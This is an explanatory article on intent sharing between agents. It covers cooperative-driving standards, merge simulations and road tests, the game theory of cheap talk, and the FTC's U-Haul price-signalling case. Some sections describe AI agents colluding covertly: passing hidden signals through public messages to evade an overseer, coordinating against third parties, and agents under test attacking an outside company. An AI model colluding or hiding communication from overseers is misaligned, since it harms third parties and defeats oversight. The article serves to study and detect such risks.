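# Intent sharing between autonomous agents: safety gains and collusion risks

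## What intent sharing is, and when coordination becomes collusion

In intent sharing, an agent tells others what it plans to do next. The agent can be an automated car, an aircraft, a program that sets prices, or an AI system that carries out tasks with little human help. Connected cars and aircraft can use a message such as "I will hold" to keep out of each other's way. Sellers can use the same message to keep prices up, and AI agents can use intent sharing to work together against the people they serve.

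### "I will hold" on a road and in a market

An automated car is waiting to join a main road as a second car, which has the right of way, approaches on that road. Deng, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiation*, model this with a conflict zone, a 20-metre stretch that the two cars must not occupy at the same time. With the car length and acceleration limits they chose, the waiting car, nearly at a standstill 10 metres before the zone, needs about 4.2 seconds to clear the far end. If the other car is 87 metres away and holds its speed of 17.9 metres per second (64 km/h), it enters the zone after 4.9 seconds and the merge works, with 0.7 seconds to spare. If it accelerates as hard as it can, it arrives after 3.7 seconds, while the first car is still there. The approaching car's current position and speed are the same in both cases, so the waiting car can't determine from them which will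 happen, but a message from the other car saying "I will hold" provides the missing information.

A market example is the case that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against U-Haul, the country's largest consumer truck rental company, over messages to its rival Budget. According to the FTC's *U-Haul International, Inc. and AMERCO* (2010), competition from Budget was forcing U-Haul to lower its one-way rates. In 2006 U-Haul's chairman, Edward Shoen, told regional managers to raise their rates, let Budget know, and return to the old rates if Budget did not follow. A year later the Tampa manager called several Budget branches, encouraged them to raise their rates, and reported to his superiors, "And they did." In the FTC's reading, Budget learned from him that U-Haul would not undercut it if it charged more. Such a message would be a statement of intent like "I will hold", but about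 a price. By the FTC's figures, the two companies controlled more than 70 percent of the do-it-yourself one-way business, so customers had few alternatives. These are allegations; U-Haul settled without admitting a violation, and the FTC did not allege that the companies had reached an agreement.

Both messages remove a doubt that kept the receiver from acting. The waiting car could not go because the other car might speed up, and Budget had reason not to raise its rates because U-Haul might keep its own low and take Budget's customers. On the road, that doubt causes danger and delay, so people nearby are better off without it. In the rental market, the doubt protects renters by keeping rates down, and they take no part in the exchange. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at who bears the consequences, because the wording of the messages does not distinguish them.

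### State sharing, intent sharing and negotiation

Traffic engineers have the most developed vocabulary for such messages. SAE International, a vehicle engineering standards body, issued its standard J3216 in 2020. The current revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), has four classes of cooperation: status sharing, intent sharing, agreement seeking and prescriptive cooperation.

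Status sharing, or more generally state sharing, means telling others about an agent's present condition and what it perceives around it. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) describes it as "Here I am, and here is what I see." The entry is part of an EU-funded taxonomy and reproduces the 2021 wording of J3216. A car might send its own speed and that of the car in front, or a device at a crossing might warn drivers of a pedestrian. In a market, a seller does the equivalent by posting a price.

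Intent-sharing messages describe the future, such as a car's planned path or the time at which a traffic light will change. *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, points out that road users have always shared intent through turn signals and hand signals. But drivers sometimes forget to signal, or swerve around a pothole without warning. A radio message can also carry much more information than an indicator lamp. In the protocol from *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026), each car broadcasts its path over the next few seconds at least once a second. Deng and colleagues use a looser form, in which cars send upper and lower bounds on their future speed and acceleration ten times a second. The tighter the bounds, the more the receiver can safely do; "I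 will hold" is the limiting case, where both acceleration bounds are zero. However, a precise message can mislead the receiver if the sender is wrong about itself. ETSI gives the example of a car whose position error places its announced path in a different lane from the one it means to use.

*Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) notes that intent sharing is an optional part of SAE's standard for manoeuvre messages, and that ETSI has also made a car's future path an optional part of its basic awareness message.

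Agreement seeking is J3216's term for what is usually called negotiation, in which agents exchange requests and replies until they agree on who does what. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) describes intent sharing as "What I plan to do" and says agreement seeking includes "What I want you to do". The merge shows why agreement seeking is sometimes necessary. If the approaching car is 56 metres away instead of 87 and holds its speed, it reaches the zone in 3.1 seconds, a full second before the waiting car is clear. To let the waiting car go first, it would have to brake at a little over 2 metres per second squared, which it has no reason to do unless asked. Deng and colleagues conclude that in such positions state and intent messages alone leave the waiting car where it is until the other has gone by.

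In the protocol that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues describe, the car that wants to change lanes repeats a request every 100 milliseconds. The other car either responds or keeps sending its ordinary messages, which counts as a refusal. If it accepts, the first car confirms and both carry out the manoeuvre. ETSI also allows for several rounds of counter-proposals among more than two vehicles. Under J3216, a participant can depart from an agreed plan when circumstances change, and every vehicle must drive competently whatever the others do.

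Intent sharing and negotiation are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) considers cars that broadcast a path they would like to take alongside the one they plan to take, so that others might make room. This already counts as agreement seeking, even though no car has made an explicit request. U-Haul's public statements had much the same form. On an earnings call in February 2008, Shoen said that U-Haul would wait a while longer for Budget to match its higher rates and would otherwise lower them, and that a difference of 3 to 5 percent was acceptable. Although phrased as a plan, this was in substance a request with terms attached, and by the traffic engineers' test it opens a negotiation. The FTC's theory of harm does not depend on this distinction, because an invitation that nobody accepts can still help rivals coordinate by disclosing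 the sender's intentions.

In the last class, prescriptive cooperation, one party gives an instruction and the other follows it, as drivers do at a red light. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) summarizes this as "I will do as directed." *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) gives the example of a road operator instructing particular vehicles without needing their agreement. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes roadside equipment directing a merge. Designers can also combine the classes. In *CoSafe* (2026), automated cars send their state and planned path to a roadside unit, which returns a safe path only to the cars it has flagged as unsafe. The unit acts as a supervisor, so the cars do not need to negotiate the correction with each other.

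### Three questions that define collusion

Collusion is coordination that serves the agents or their goals, either to the detriment of a third party or against the wishes of those the agents work for. To recognise it, one can ask who gains, who loses, and whether the overseer approved. The overseer is the person, organisation or system responsible for checking the agents' actions.

The first two questions have a formal version. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, discuss a 2023 definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, who started from three customary elements: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at others' expense. Foxabbott and colleagues dropped the first two, on the ground that victims suffer the same harm without them. What remains is a comparison between two ways in which all the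 agents might behave, π and π′. Write U for how well an agent does. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

- U_j(π′) > U_j(π) for every colluder j, and
- U_i(π′) < U_i(π) for every victim i.

It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

Rose and colleagues object that this requires a known utility for every agent, and that it is unclear whether AI agents built on language models have coherent utilities. They point to the 2026 incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. The attack harmed an outside company, and no agent was obviously better off, except by the goals OpenAI had set for the test. They therefore let the platform's operator or other outside parties judge which actions are harmful. This approach seems right for AI agents, and it is the reason for the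 third question. It also avoids having to establish an agent's state of mind. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense.

When one car asks another to make room, the waiting car benefits. The car that makes room sometimes loses a little time in simulations by Deng and colleagues, but it accepted the request, and standards bodies want such exchanges to happen. The FTC forbids truck rental companies from trying to raise rates together, which would benefit both companies at renters' expense.

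Intent sharing can become collusion on roads as well as in markets. A taxi company's automated cars could yield to each other but never to other cars. Each merge would be safe, and each message would look like any other safety message, but other drivers would wait longer, and no road authority would have approved this private right of way. That would be collusion, even though the cars used only the kinds of cooperation defined in J3216. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, also counts it as collusion when AI agents with complementary interests, and so no rivalry to overcome, cooperate in a way that people do not want. For such agents, asking "who gains?" may reveal little, so the judgment depends mainly on the other two questions.

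### Open, covert and tacit collusion

Open collusion takes place where the overseer can see it. Shoen's earnings call was an open attempt to collude. He knew that Budget's people would follow the call, and investors and officials could hear it too.

Covert collusion, also called secret collusion, is collusion that the agents hide from the overseer. They may use a channel (any means by which one agent's output can reach another) that the overseer does not know about. They may also talk in plain view and hide only the meaning, as in a test by Rose and colleagues where AI agents at a blackjack table pass card-counting information through public signals. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) established secret collusion among AI agents as a field of study.

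Agents can collude tacitly, without exchanging messages, by reacting to each other's actions until they settle into a pattern that harms someone else. Hammond's survey gives an example from Germany, where many petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing programs from 2017. Adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across non-monopoly markets. The survey takes this as strong evidence that the programs adapted to collude, though the collusion is inferred from margins.

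The distinction between tacit collusion and the other kinds may not hold for AI agents. According to the survey, two agents' behaviour can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. For example, two copies of one model might arrive at the same price because they reason alike. Rose and colleagues say collusion requires communication, but they count watching another agent's past actions as communication, so their definition still includes much tacit collusion.

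### Who the overseer is

Air traffic control oversees aircraft, and the road authority oversees road users. J3216 gives road authorities unusual power, because under prescriptive cooperation a transport authority may direct any relevant road user. Under ETSI's approach, anyone else would need special permission from an authority to issue such commands. A competition authority works more slowly and less directly. The FTC settled with U-Haul in June 2010 over messages that began in 2006, and it depended on documents from U-Haul, which had blacked out many of the sentences that the complaint later quoted. The resulting 20-year order bars U-Haul from inviting rivals to fix prices.

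The overseer of AI agents is usually their developer or the company that operates them. It can often read everything the agents write to each other and, if it has access to the models, examine their internal activity. No competition authority can monitor a company's managers this closely. But the overseer may never have decided which forms of coordination it approves of, and it can read only the channels it knows about.

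Evidence on intent sharing and collusion comes from game theory, simulations, road tests, the operating record of airborne collision avoidance, competition cases, experiments with AI agents, incident investigations, and tests of monitors, the people or programs that look for signs of collusion. The evidence that intent sharing improves safety comes mostly from vehicles and aircraft, while the evidence that it helps agents collude comes from markets and AI agents.

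## What game theory says about announcing a plan

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Since the early 1980s, economists have used it to work out when a listener should believe a stated plan, and what changes if the listener believes it. Two small games, one about aircraft and one about prices, illustrate most of what they found.

### Two aircraft, two choices

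Two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height, and each can climb or descend. They collide if both make the same choice and pass safely otherwise. Neither crew prefers climbing to descending. If each crew picks at random, with equal probability, the aircraft collide half the time.

Suppose aircraft A first announces "I will climb". B hears this and descends, and the failure rate falls to zero. If the radio loses 5% of messages, B picks at random when a message is lost, so half of those times it also climbs. The failure rate is then 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%.

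So far only one aircraft has announced its plan. When both announce at once, they name the same direction half the time, and if each then gives way to the other, they are on a collision course again. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call this the "sidewalk shuffle", after pedestrians who keep stepping into each other's path. More announcements solve the problem when both sides want the same thing. If the aircraft announce again after every clash, the chance that they are still clashing halves with each round, to 12.5% after three. But they may not have time for three rounds. A tie-break rule, under which the aircraft with the lower identification number keeps its plan and the other gives way, needs only one. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, breaks ties by the aircraft's radio addresses. When the lower number has priority, only that aircraft's message matters, so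 with 5% of messages lost the failure rate is again 2.5%.

A stricter rule, that the lower-numbered aircraft always climbs, would make the announcement unnecessary, but it would sometimes tell an aircraft that is already descending to climb. Farrell and Rabin make the same complaint about conventions in general. In their example, two friends who can't talk both go to the diner by the station because it is their town's usual meeting place, and the meal is worth 1 to each. If one of them can say "I'm off to Eatery 2", they both go there and have a better meal, worth 3 to each.

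Merging cars differ from the aircraft because each driver would rather go first, though both want to avoid a crash. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied this pattern in companies deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. He found that talk sometimes helps them coordinate, but never ensures that they do if there is even a small conflict over who gets the better role. Right of way does for cars what the identification number does for aircraft, and it may work better than talk when nobody knows who should speak first.

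### When to believe a stated plan

Economists call a message like "I will climb" cheap talk because sending it does not directly affect the sender's payoff, it does not bind the sender, and the receiver can't verify it. A could say it and then descend. Farrell and Rabin give two tests for whether B should believe it anyway.

- A message is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when it is true, and only then.
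- A message is self-committing if, once the receiver believes it, the sender has a reason to carry it out.

A's announcement passes both tests. If A planned to descend, falsely announcing a climb would make B descend too, so A has no reason to lie. Once B believes the announcement and descends, climbing is A's only safe choice.

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that passing the second test alone is not enough. In Farrell and Rabin's version of his example, Artemis and Calliope each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. Artemis says she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis does best to keep her word, so the message is self-committing. But if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she also wants Calliope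 to hunt stag, because that raises her own catch from 7 to 8. She would say the same thing either way, so on Aumann's argument Calliope learns nothing from the message.

How much this matters depends on how sure the listener has to be. If p is the chance that Artemis really hunts stag, Calliope expects 9p from the stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if p is above 7/8. An aircraft that receives the message "I will climb" should descend if the sender is more likely than not to climb. A slightly doubtful message is therefore enough for the aircraft but may be useless to the hunters.

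Farrell and Rabin acknowledged that Aumann's argument had merit but suspected that talk would lead people to hunt stag anyway. Experiments with human players have had mixed results. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found strong coordination on the better outcome when senders chose their message before their action. But in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, agreements were fragile, as Aumann had argued, when players strictly preferred that their opponent make a particular choice.

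*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when interests partly conflict, a sender who knows more than the receiver can still communicate, but only by reporting a range in which the truth lies. Suppose a car will reach a junction within the next ten seconds, and a waiting car considers every moment equally likely. The approaching car wants more room, so it would like the waiting car to expect it one second before it will actually arrive. If it could name an exact time, it would always subtract a second, the waiting car would learn to add the second back, and exact times would lose their meaning.

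The messages "within seven seconds" and "later than seven seconds" do keep their meaning. The waiting car will expect an arrival at 3.5 seconds on average after the first message and 8.5 after the second. A car due at exactly seven seconds would like the other to expect it at six, halfway between those averages, so it has no preference. Cars due sooner prefer the first message and cars due later prefer the second, so none of them gains by lying. This assumes that expecting a car too early is as bad for that car as expecting it too late by the same amount. With a one-second exaggeration, no finer set of messages would work. If the approaching car wants to exaggerate by 2.5 seconds or more, even these two messages fail and the waiting car learns nothing.

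There is also always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message, so the speaker has no reason to send informative ones. Farrell and Rabin regard this as absurd for people who share a language. Connected vehicles have message standards that serve as a shared language.

### The arithmetic of a high price

In the second game, two sellers set their prices each period. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2007) gives the general form. Each seller earns C per period if both collude by keeping the price high, and N if both compete. A seller that undercuts while the other keeps its price high earns D in that period, where D > C > N. The calculations below use C = 10, D = 18 and N = 6.

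In a single period, each seller does better by charging the low price whatever the other does. Promises can't help, because a seller that believes its rival will keep the price high has all the more to gain from undercutting it. Repetition changes this, because a seller that undercuts today can lose the high price tomorrow. Suppose that each seller keeps its price high until the other undercuts, and then competes for ever. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a seller gives to the next period's profit compared with this period's. Then

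- keeping the price high is worth C + dC + d²C + … = C/(1 − d), and
- undercutting is worth D + dN + d²N + … = D + dN/(1 − d).

The high price lasts if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives C ≥ (1 − d)D + dN, and rearranging gives

d ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With these profits the threshold is 8/12, or 2/3. A patient seller with d = 0.9 earns 100 by keeping the price high and 72 by undercutting. At d = 0.5 it earns 20 by keeping the price high and 24 by undercutting, so it undercuts. If d depended only on interest rates, a d of 2/3 would mean an interest rate of 50% per period, and sellers that change prices every week would have a d well above the threshold. Doubt about whether the market will still exist next week lowers d.

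Talk does not change this threshold. An announcement binds nobody and has no direct effect on profits, so it leaves C, D, N and d unchanged. Sellers with d = 0.5 will still undercut each other whatever they promise, while sellers with d = 0.9 could in principle keep the price high without communicating. This is awkward for competition law, which treats sellers who agreed on a price very differently from sellers who reached it silently.

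### What talk does change

When d clears the threshold, the sellers can sustain a high price, but they won't necessarily do so. Two sellers with d = 0.9 can also compete forever at 6 each, because neither gains by raising its price alone. Many prices in between can last too. The sellers can settle on one of these outcomes by talking.

The more patient the sellers are, the less they need it. Suppose a seller that raises its price alone earns only 2 in that period, and both sellers compete from then on. At d = 0.9, raising the price is the better choice if the seller thinks its rival is more than 12.5% likely to do the same. At d = 0.7, just above the threshold, it needs to be more than 75% sure. A message that raises its confidence from 50% to 80% would therefore reverse its choice at d = 0.7 but make no difference at d = 0.9. U-Haul's 2006 plan fits this picture well. Telling Budget about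 the higher rates made Budget more likely to follow, and being ready to return to the old rates limited U-Haul's loss if Budget didn't.

Farrell and Rabin test whether a rival should believe such a message, using the invitation "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine". Like the stag hunter's message, it is self-committing if both sellers are patient, but it is not self-signalling, because a seller that means to cheat also wants its rival to accept. In the pricing game at d = 0.9, a cheat earns 72 if its rival raises its price, and 60 if the rival never does. Farrell and Rabin add that the invitation becomes self-signalling if the punishment for cheating is bad enough, and think this may be so in practice. With these numbers, a cheat would no longer want its rival to accept if the price war that followed left the cheat with less than about 4.7 per period instead of 6, provided the rival would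 really go through with such a war.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) had people play a game in which cooperation could last only if both players understood that cheating would bring punishment. A credible threat to punish cheating was the most effective message, and promises to collude also helped. When players could choose only from a limited set of messages, they made no credible threats, even though the set allowed threats of punishment.

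*The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (2016) compares price announcements alone with free written conversation in another experiment. When the sellers differed, announcements raised prices, but there was little sign of coordination. With free conversation, sellers coordinated on high prices in every market structure tested. The advantage of conversation was greater when there were more sellers and when they differed, probably because such sellers have more to agree on than a price alone can convey.

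Talk can also change how quickly sellers detect cheating. The threshold of 2/3 applies when a seller sees its rival's price cut after one period. If noticing takes k periods, the cheating seller earns 18 in each of them, and the condition for keeping prices high becomes dᵏ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N). A seller with d = 0.8 keeps its price high if its rival would notice a cut after one period, since 0.8 is above 2/3. The seller cheats if its rival would need two periods, since 0.8² is 0.64, which is below 2/3. So two sellers who agree to show each other their recent invoices could keep up a price that they otherwise couldn't.

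A seller often can't see its rival's prices because discounts are secret. It sees only its own sales, and a bad month may mean that the rival cheated or that demand was low. Starting a price war after every bad month makes collusion very costly, but never starting one lets the rival cheat freely. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) showed that communication can solve this problem. In its equilibria, players voluntarily report what they have observed, and sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of cooperative outcomes. Olivier Compte reached a similar result the same year. According to Aoyagi (2005), all players in both models report publicly and simultaneously, so nobody can adjust a report to fit the others'. A report can also be made to affect only the other players' payoffs, so its sender gains nothing by lying.

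These results show that collusion is possible with talk, but not that it would fail without it. Awaya and Krishna remark that the link between communication and cooperation seems self-evident, yet it is not clear how to establish it formally. Their 2016 model of secret price cuts does so for some markets. In it, the sellers' sales rise and fall together while all of them charge the agreed price, and much less so once one undercuts the others. Each seller reports whether its sales were high or low, but nothing about future prices, and mismatched reports set off a price war. A seller that undercuts doesn't know what its rivals sold, so it can't make up a report that is sure to match. For a given d, these reports let the sellers get close to the full collusive profit, and closer than they could without communicating.

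### Private plans, public announcements and past data

Kühn (2001), in *Fighting collusion by regulating communication between firms*, proposed that authorities fight collusion indirectly, by targeting communication that is especially likely to help firms collude and that firms could give up without losing much efficiency. Private talk between rivals about the prices they plan to charge meets both conditions. Caffarra and Kühn, in *The cost of simplistic rules for assessing information exchange*, report a consensus that such talk should always count as direct evidence of collusion, because it is crucial for coordinating and there is no good efficiency argument for it.

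Public announcements are harder to condemn because buyers can use them too. A builder who knows next month's price of cement can buy early or look elsewhere. Overgaard and Møllgaard ask whether an announcement reaches buyers, whether the seller can take it back, and whether it commits the seller to them. A seller that must honour a published price is not engaged in cheap talk, while one that speaks only to its rival can drop the plan without penalty. But the OECD (2012), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warned that public statements about future strategy can still give competitors a focal point, an obvious outcome to coordinate on. Renters could do little with U-Haul's announcement that it would wait a while longer for Budget.

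Data about past sales and current demand have many legitimate uses, such as comparing costs or planning production. Caffarra and Kühn therefore think that sharing them should never count as conclusive evidence of collusion, although authorities may limit it as a precaution. They cite a British case in which tractor makers shared data so detailed that every sale was identifiable. The companies could have had the same benefits from aggregated figures, which make it harder to identify and punish a company that breaks a collusive agreement. But if there are only two sellers, each can calculate the other's sales by subtracting its own from the industry total. OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) similarly finds that aggregated data can facilitate coordination if they allow precise enough inferences about rivals.

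Kühn treats talk about the future as worse than data about the past, even though detection plays a large role in the models. His ranking seems to depend less on how much each kind of communication helps collusion than on whether companies have an innocent reason for it. Caffarra and Kühn say that theory predicts, with fair confidence, a large effect on monitoring, while the factors that help companies reach an agreement are "extremely poorly understood". The OECD is readier to accept that shared information also helps rivals reach a common understanding.

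The main efficiency objection to this point comes from Doyle and Snyder, whose 1999 study of American carmakers' production plans argued that a production forecast is the only effective way for a company to convey what it privately knows about demand. If so, talk about the future can carry useful information about the present. Kühn is sceptical, but he does not treat private talk about planned output as conclusive evidence of collusion, which is how he treats private talk about planned prices.

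Caffarra and Kühn take their example of a useful exchange from the supply of jet fuel at Italian airports. Oil companies there share storage tanks and refuelling crews, and the crews need to know how much fuel each company has contracted to deliver to each airline. Italy's competition authority treated the exchange of this data as evidence of collusion and fined six suppliers €315 million in total. Caffarra and Kühn argue that a breakdown of deliveries does not help the companies police a cartel, because they compete for contracts and not for each delivery. Their argument is reasonable, but they had advised one of the companies involved.

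The merging cars have an obvious innocent reason to share plans, so a general ban on private messages about future conduct would remove their most valuable message. Kühn's argument works for prices because rivals have no comparable need to know each other's next price.

### How far AI agents resemble the players

These models do not show whether real AI agents behave like the players in them, who know what every outcome is worth to them and choose the action with the best outcome for themselves. Rose and colleagues doubted that agents built on language models have coherent utilities at all. It is also unclear what d would be for such an agent. The designer of a simple pricing program may set d as a number, but an agent that a company starts for one task and then shuts down has no next period of its own. Taken literally, the model implies that this agent will undercut. It may instead keep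 the price high because it is considering the company's long-run profit or imitating what a human manager would do.

Another difference, which Farrell and Rabin note, is that people lie less and question each other's statements less than game theory suggests they should. Developers also train AI agents to be truthful. An agent with a reputation for never lying could credibly say "I will hunt stag", even though the message fails the self-signalling test. This would help agents work together on a legitimate task, but it would also make an invitation to fix prices more credible.

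The game theory here assumes that each player chooses separately, but two copies of one AI model may not. Reasoning alike could help two sellers keep a price high. But two aircraft that reason alike, with nothing to tell them apart, would both climb or both descend. They would collide every time, instead of half the time as they would if each chose independently at random.

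## Simulations and road tests of vehicles that share their plans

Game theory can show when a waiting car should believe the message "I will hold", but not how much the car gains by believing it. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Toyota have measured that gain with a method called conflict analysis. *Conflict Analysis for Cooperative Maneuvering With Status and Intent Sharing* (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, 2022) calculates it for a car joining a main road.

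### How a car uses a declared plan

To merge ahead, the waiting car must clear the far end of the conflict zone before the other car enters it. It therefore calculates how soon it can clear the zone and how far the other car could travel in that time.

In the merge that Deng and colleagues model, the waiting car needs 4.2 seconds. In that time the other car, which starts at 17.9 metres per second, covers 100 metres if it accelerates as hard as it can, 74 metres if it holds its speed, and 40 metres if it brakes as hard as it can. If all the waiting car knows is the other car's position and speed, there are three possibilities:

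- If the other car is more than 100 metres from the zone, the waiting car can go, whatever the other does.
- If it is between 40 and 100 metres away, the outcome depends on what the other car does.
- If it is less than 40 metres away, the waiting car can't clear the zone in time.

Wang and colleagues colour these regions green, yellow and red. If the other car declares that it will not accelerate or brake by more than 1 metre per second squared, it will cover between 66 and 83 metres, so the yellow region shrinks from 60 metres to 17. If it declares that it will hold its speed exactly, the yellow region disappears and green meets red at 74 metres. Wang and colleagues prove that a true declaration never shrinks the green or red region or enlarges the yellow one.

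The larger red region is also useful. When the other car is 56 metres away, the waiting car cannot determine from position and speed alone whether to go, but the declared limit of 1 metre per second squared shows that it should not.

A similar calculation covers merging behind, where the car must be able to slow down enough to reach the zone after the other has left. A car standing at a junction can always do this, but a car already rolling down a ramp may not be able to. With the limits Wang and colleagues chose, one state message is enough to guarantee a safe merge, either ahead or behind, if it arrives while the other car is at least 124 metres from the zone. A cautious car with a good radio can therefore stay safe without receiving other cars' plans, and intent sharing mostly reduces unnecessary waiting. Intent sharing improves safety when the first message arrives late. From some positions,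 merging ahead is then yellow and merging behind is not green, and a declared plan can turn one of them green.

### Tests at Mcity and on Michigan highways

Wang and colleagues compared their chart with real driving at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. One car approached on cruise control at 13.4 metres per second (30 miles per hour). A human driver started from rest beside the main road and decided whether to pull out ahead of that car. Most of the successful merges ahead began in the green region and none began in the red, while most conflicts began in the yellow or red. In one run that began in the red region, the driver pulled out, then had to slow down and merge behind the other car. In a simulation from the same starting point, an automated car using the chart chose to merge behind from the outset and had no conflict.

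They then simulated an automated car on a ramp, using a recorded trip on the US-23 highway for the main-road car. With state messages alone, the ramp car had to plan on merging behind, because the main-road car might speed up. When the ramp car also received a message that the other car would stay between 21 and 27 metres per second and accelerate or brake by no more than 1 metre per second squared, it could merge ahead and finish sooner. More frequent state messages did not bring the same improvement. But the researchers took those limits from the recorded trip, so the simulated message was certain to be accurate.

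*Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering* (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024) reports the first test with actual intent messages, which were sent between production cars over commercially available radios. A computer in the waiting car beeped when it could no longer guarantee a safe merge ahead. Because this car had a human driver, the computer had to allow for the slowest start that driver was likely to make, so the green region, where a safe merge is guaranteed, was smaller than it would be for an automated car. A later beep gives the driver longer to use a safe gap.

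With state messages alone, the beep came 2.7 seconds into the run when the approaching car was on cruise control and 2.8 seconds in when its driver was slowing down. With intent messages, the times were 3.4 and 5.0 seconds. The two approaches looked much the same at first, so the warning system could not distinguish them that early without the intent messages.

In separate runs, the driver deliberately pulled out before or after the beep. Every merge that began before the beep was free of conflict. Some that began after it were also free of conflict, which is expected because the warning is based on the worst case.

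These results are encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers derived the declared limits from recordings of the same car repeating the same manoeuvre, and a driver in ordinary traffic is less predictable. The approaching car also stayed in the neighbouring lane for safety, so a conflict in the data could not become a crash.

### What happens when messages get lost

A car that misses one intent message can often rely on the previous one, because each message covers the next several seconds, whereas a crew that missed the message in the two-aircraft game had to guess. If a car sends ten messages a second and each has an independent 80% chance of being lost, the chance that none arrives in a given second is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

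The simulations support this. Wang and colleagues modelled a merge from a stop sign onto Michigan's M-14 highway. The warning came after 3.1 seconds with state messages alone, 4.3 seconds with intent messages covering the next 5 seconds, and 5.2 seconds with intent messages covering the next 10. These figures account for the message losses the team had measured on the rural US-23, where delivery was good up to about 200 metres and then declined. When cars sent ten messages a second, the warning time hardly changed whether 20% or 100% of them arrived. At lower sending rates, the benefit was more sensitive to losses. However, the simulation treats each loss as independent, whereas a truck or an overpass could block many messages in a row.

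Message format also affects how reliably plans arrive. In *Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles*, Wang, Avedisov and colleagues sent the same plan in two formats. Limits on speed and acceleration took 51 bytes, while a list of the road segments the car would occupy at each moment took 431 bytes or more, depending on how finely it divided time. The larger messages were lost more often, especially on an urban highway, but they are easier for a receiver to interpret and closer to the formats standards bodies were developing. In the team's merge simulation, intent sharing remained beneficial as long as at least 40% of messages arrived.

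### From a declared plan to an agreement

If a car still has to wait despite state and intent messages, it can ask the other car to make room, preferably early. In Deng and colleagues' simulation, both cars are clear of the junction after 11.7 seconds if the waiting car makes no request. A request when the other car is 87 metres away cuts this to 6.4 seconds, and a request at 56 metres cuts it to 9.1 seconds.

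The American standard for such exchanges is SAE J3186, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023). *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. The car that wants to manoeuvre sends a request listing what each participant would do. One refusal ends the negotiation, and the manoeuvre starts only if everyone agrees. Any participant can cancel later, for example because of a flat tyre. Ambulances and police cars use a separate procedure without negotiation.

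Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2024), in *Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations*, built a two-car version in line with the standard and chose the timings themselves. The cars exchange a request, a response and a confirmation. Intent messages cover the next 5 seconds, and a car sends a new one early if its plan changes significantly. A car that requests room gives up if the other car has not accepted after one second. If the other car accepts, it repeats its response every 100 milliseconds until it receives a confirmation. The requesting car repeats the confirmation at the same rate while it changes lanes, and abandons the attempt if it has not finished 3 seconds after the planned time.

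One weakness is that if no confirmation arrives, the responding car drops out after a second, but the requesting car still relies on it until the next ordinary intent message shows otherwise. This never happened in the simulations, where radio errors caused fewer than one in a thousand attempts to fail. Traffic was a much bigger problem. The success rate fell from 62% with 10 vehicles per kilometre in each lane to 27% with 25. In the heavier traffic, a quarter of attempts failed because the other car was already in another manoeuvre, and almost half failed after both cars had agreed, mostly because the requester couldn't complete the lane change in time.

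The European counterpart is less settled. ETSI reviewed several message formats from research projects, and the one from the German project IMAGinE lets a car communicate more than J3186 does. Each car sends its current path with a number that is positive if the car needs cooperation and negative if it is willing to help. It can also send paths it would prefer, or paths it would accept to help others. If cars report the numbers honestly, this would help them find the arrangement that inconveniences everyone least. A car that always overstated its need would get more than its share of room, which is the exaggeration problem that Crawford and Sobel described.

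### The 2025 lane-change simulation

If most failures come from traffic that develops differently than expected, better knowledge of other cars' plans should prevent many of them. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues tested this in their 2025 study by simulating a 5-kilometre highway with three lanes in each direction, where one vehicle in five was a truck. A car asked for help when a lane change would benefit it within 5 seconds, another vehicle was in the way, and a gentle one-second slowdown by that vehicle would make enough room. In one set of runs, cars assumed that the vehicles around them would keep their current speed, and in the other they used those vehicles' plans.

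The share of coordinated lane changes that succeeded rose from 57% to 85% with 15 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, and from 41% to 79% with 25. In further runs, a stationary vehicle blocked the right-hand lane. The table gives the number of attempts per vehicle per hour.

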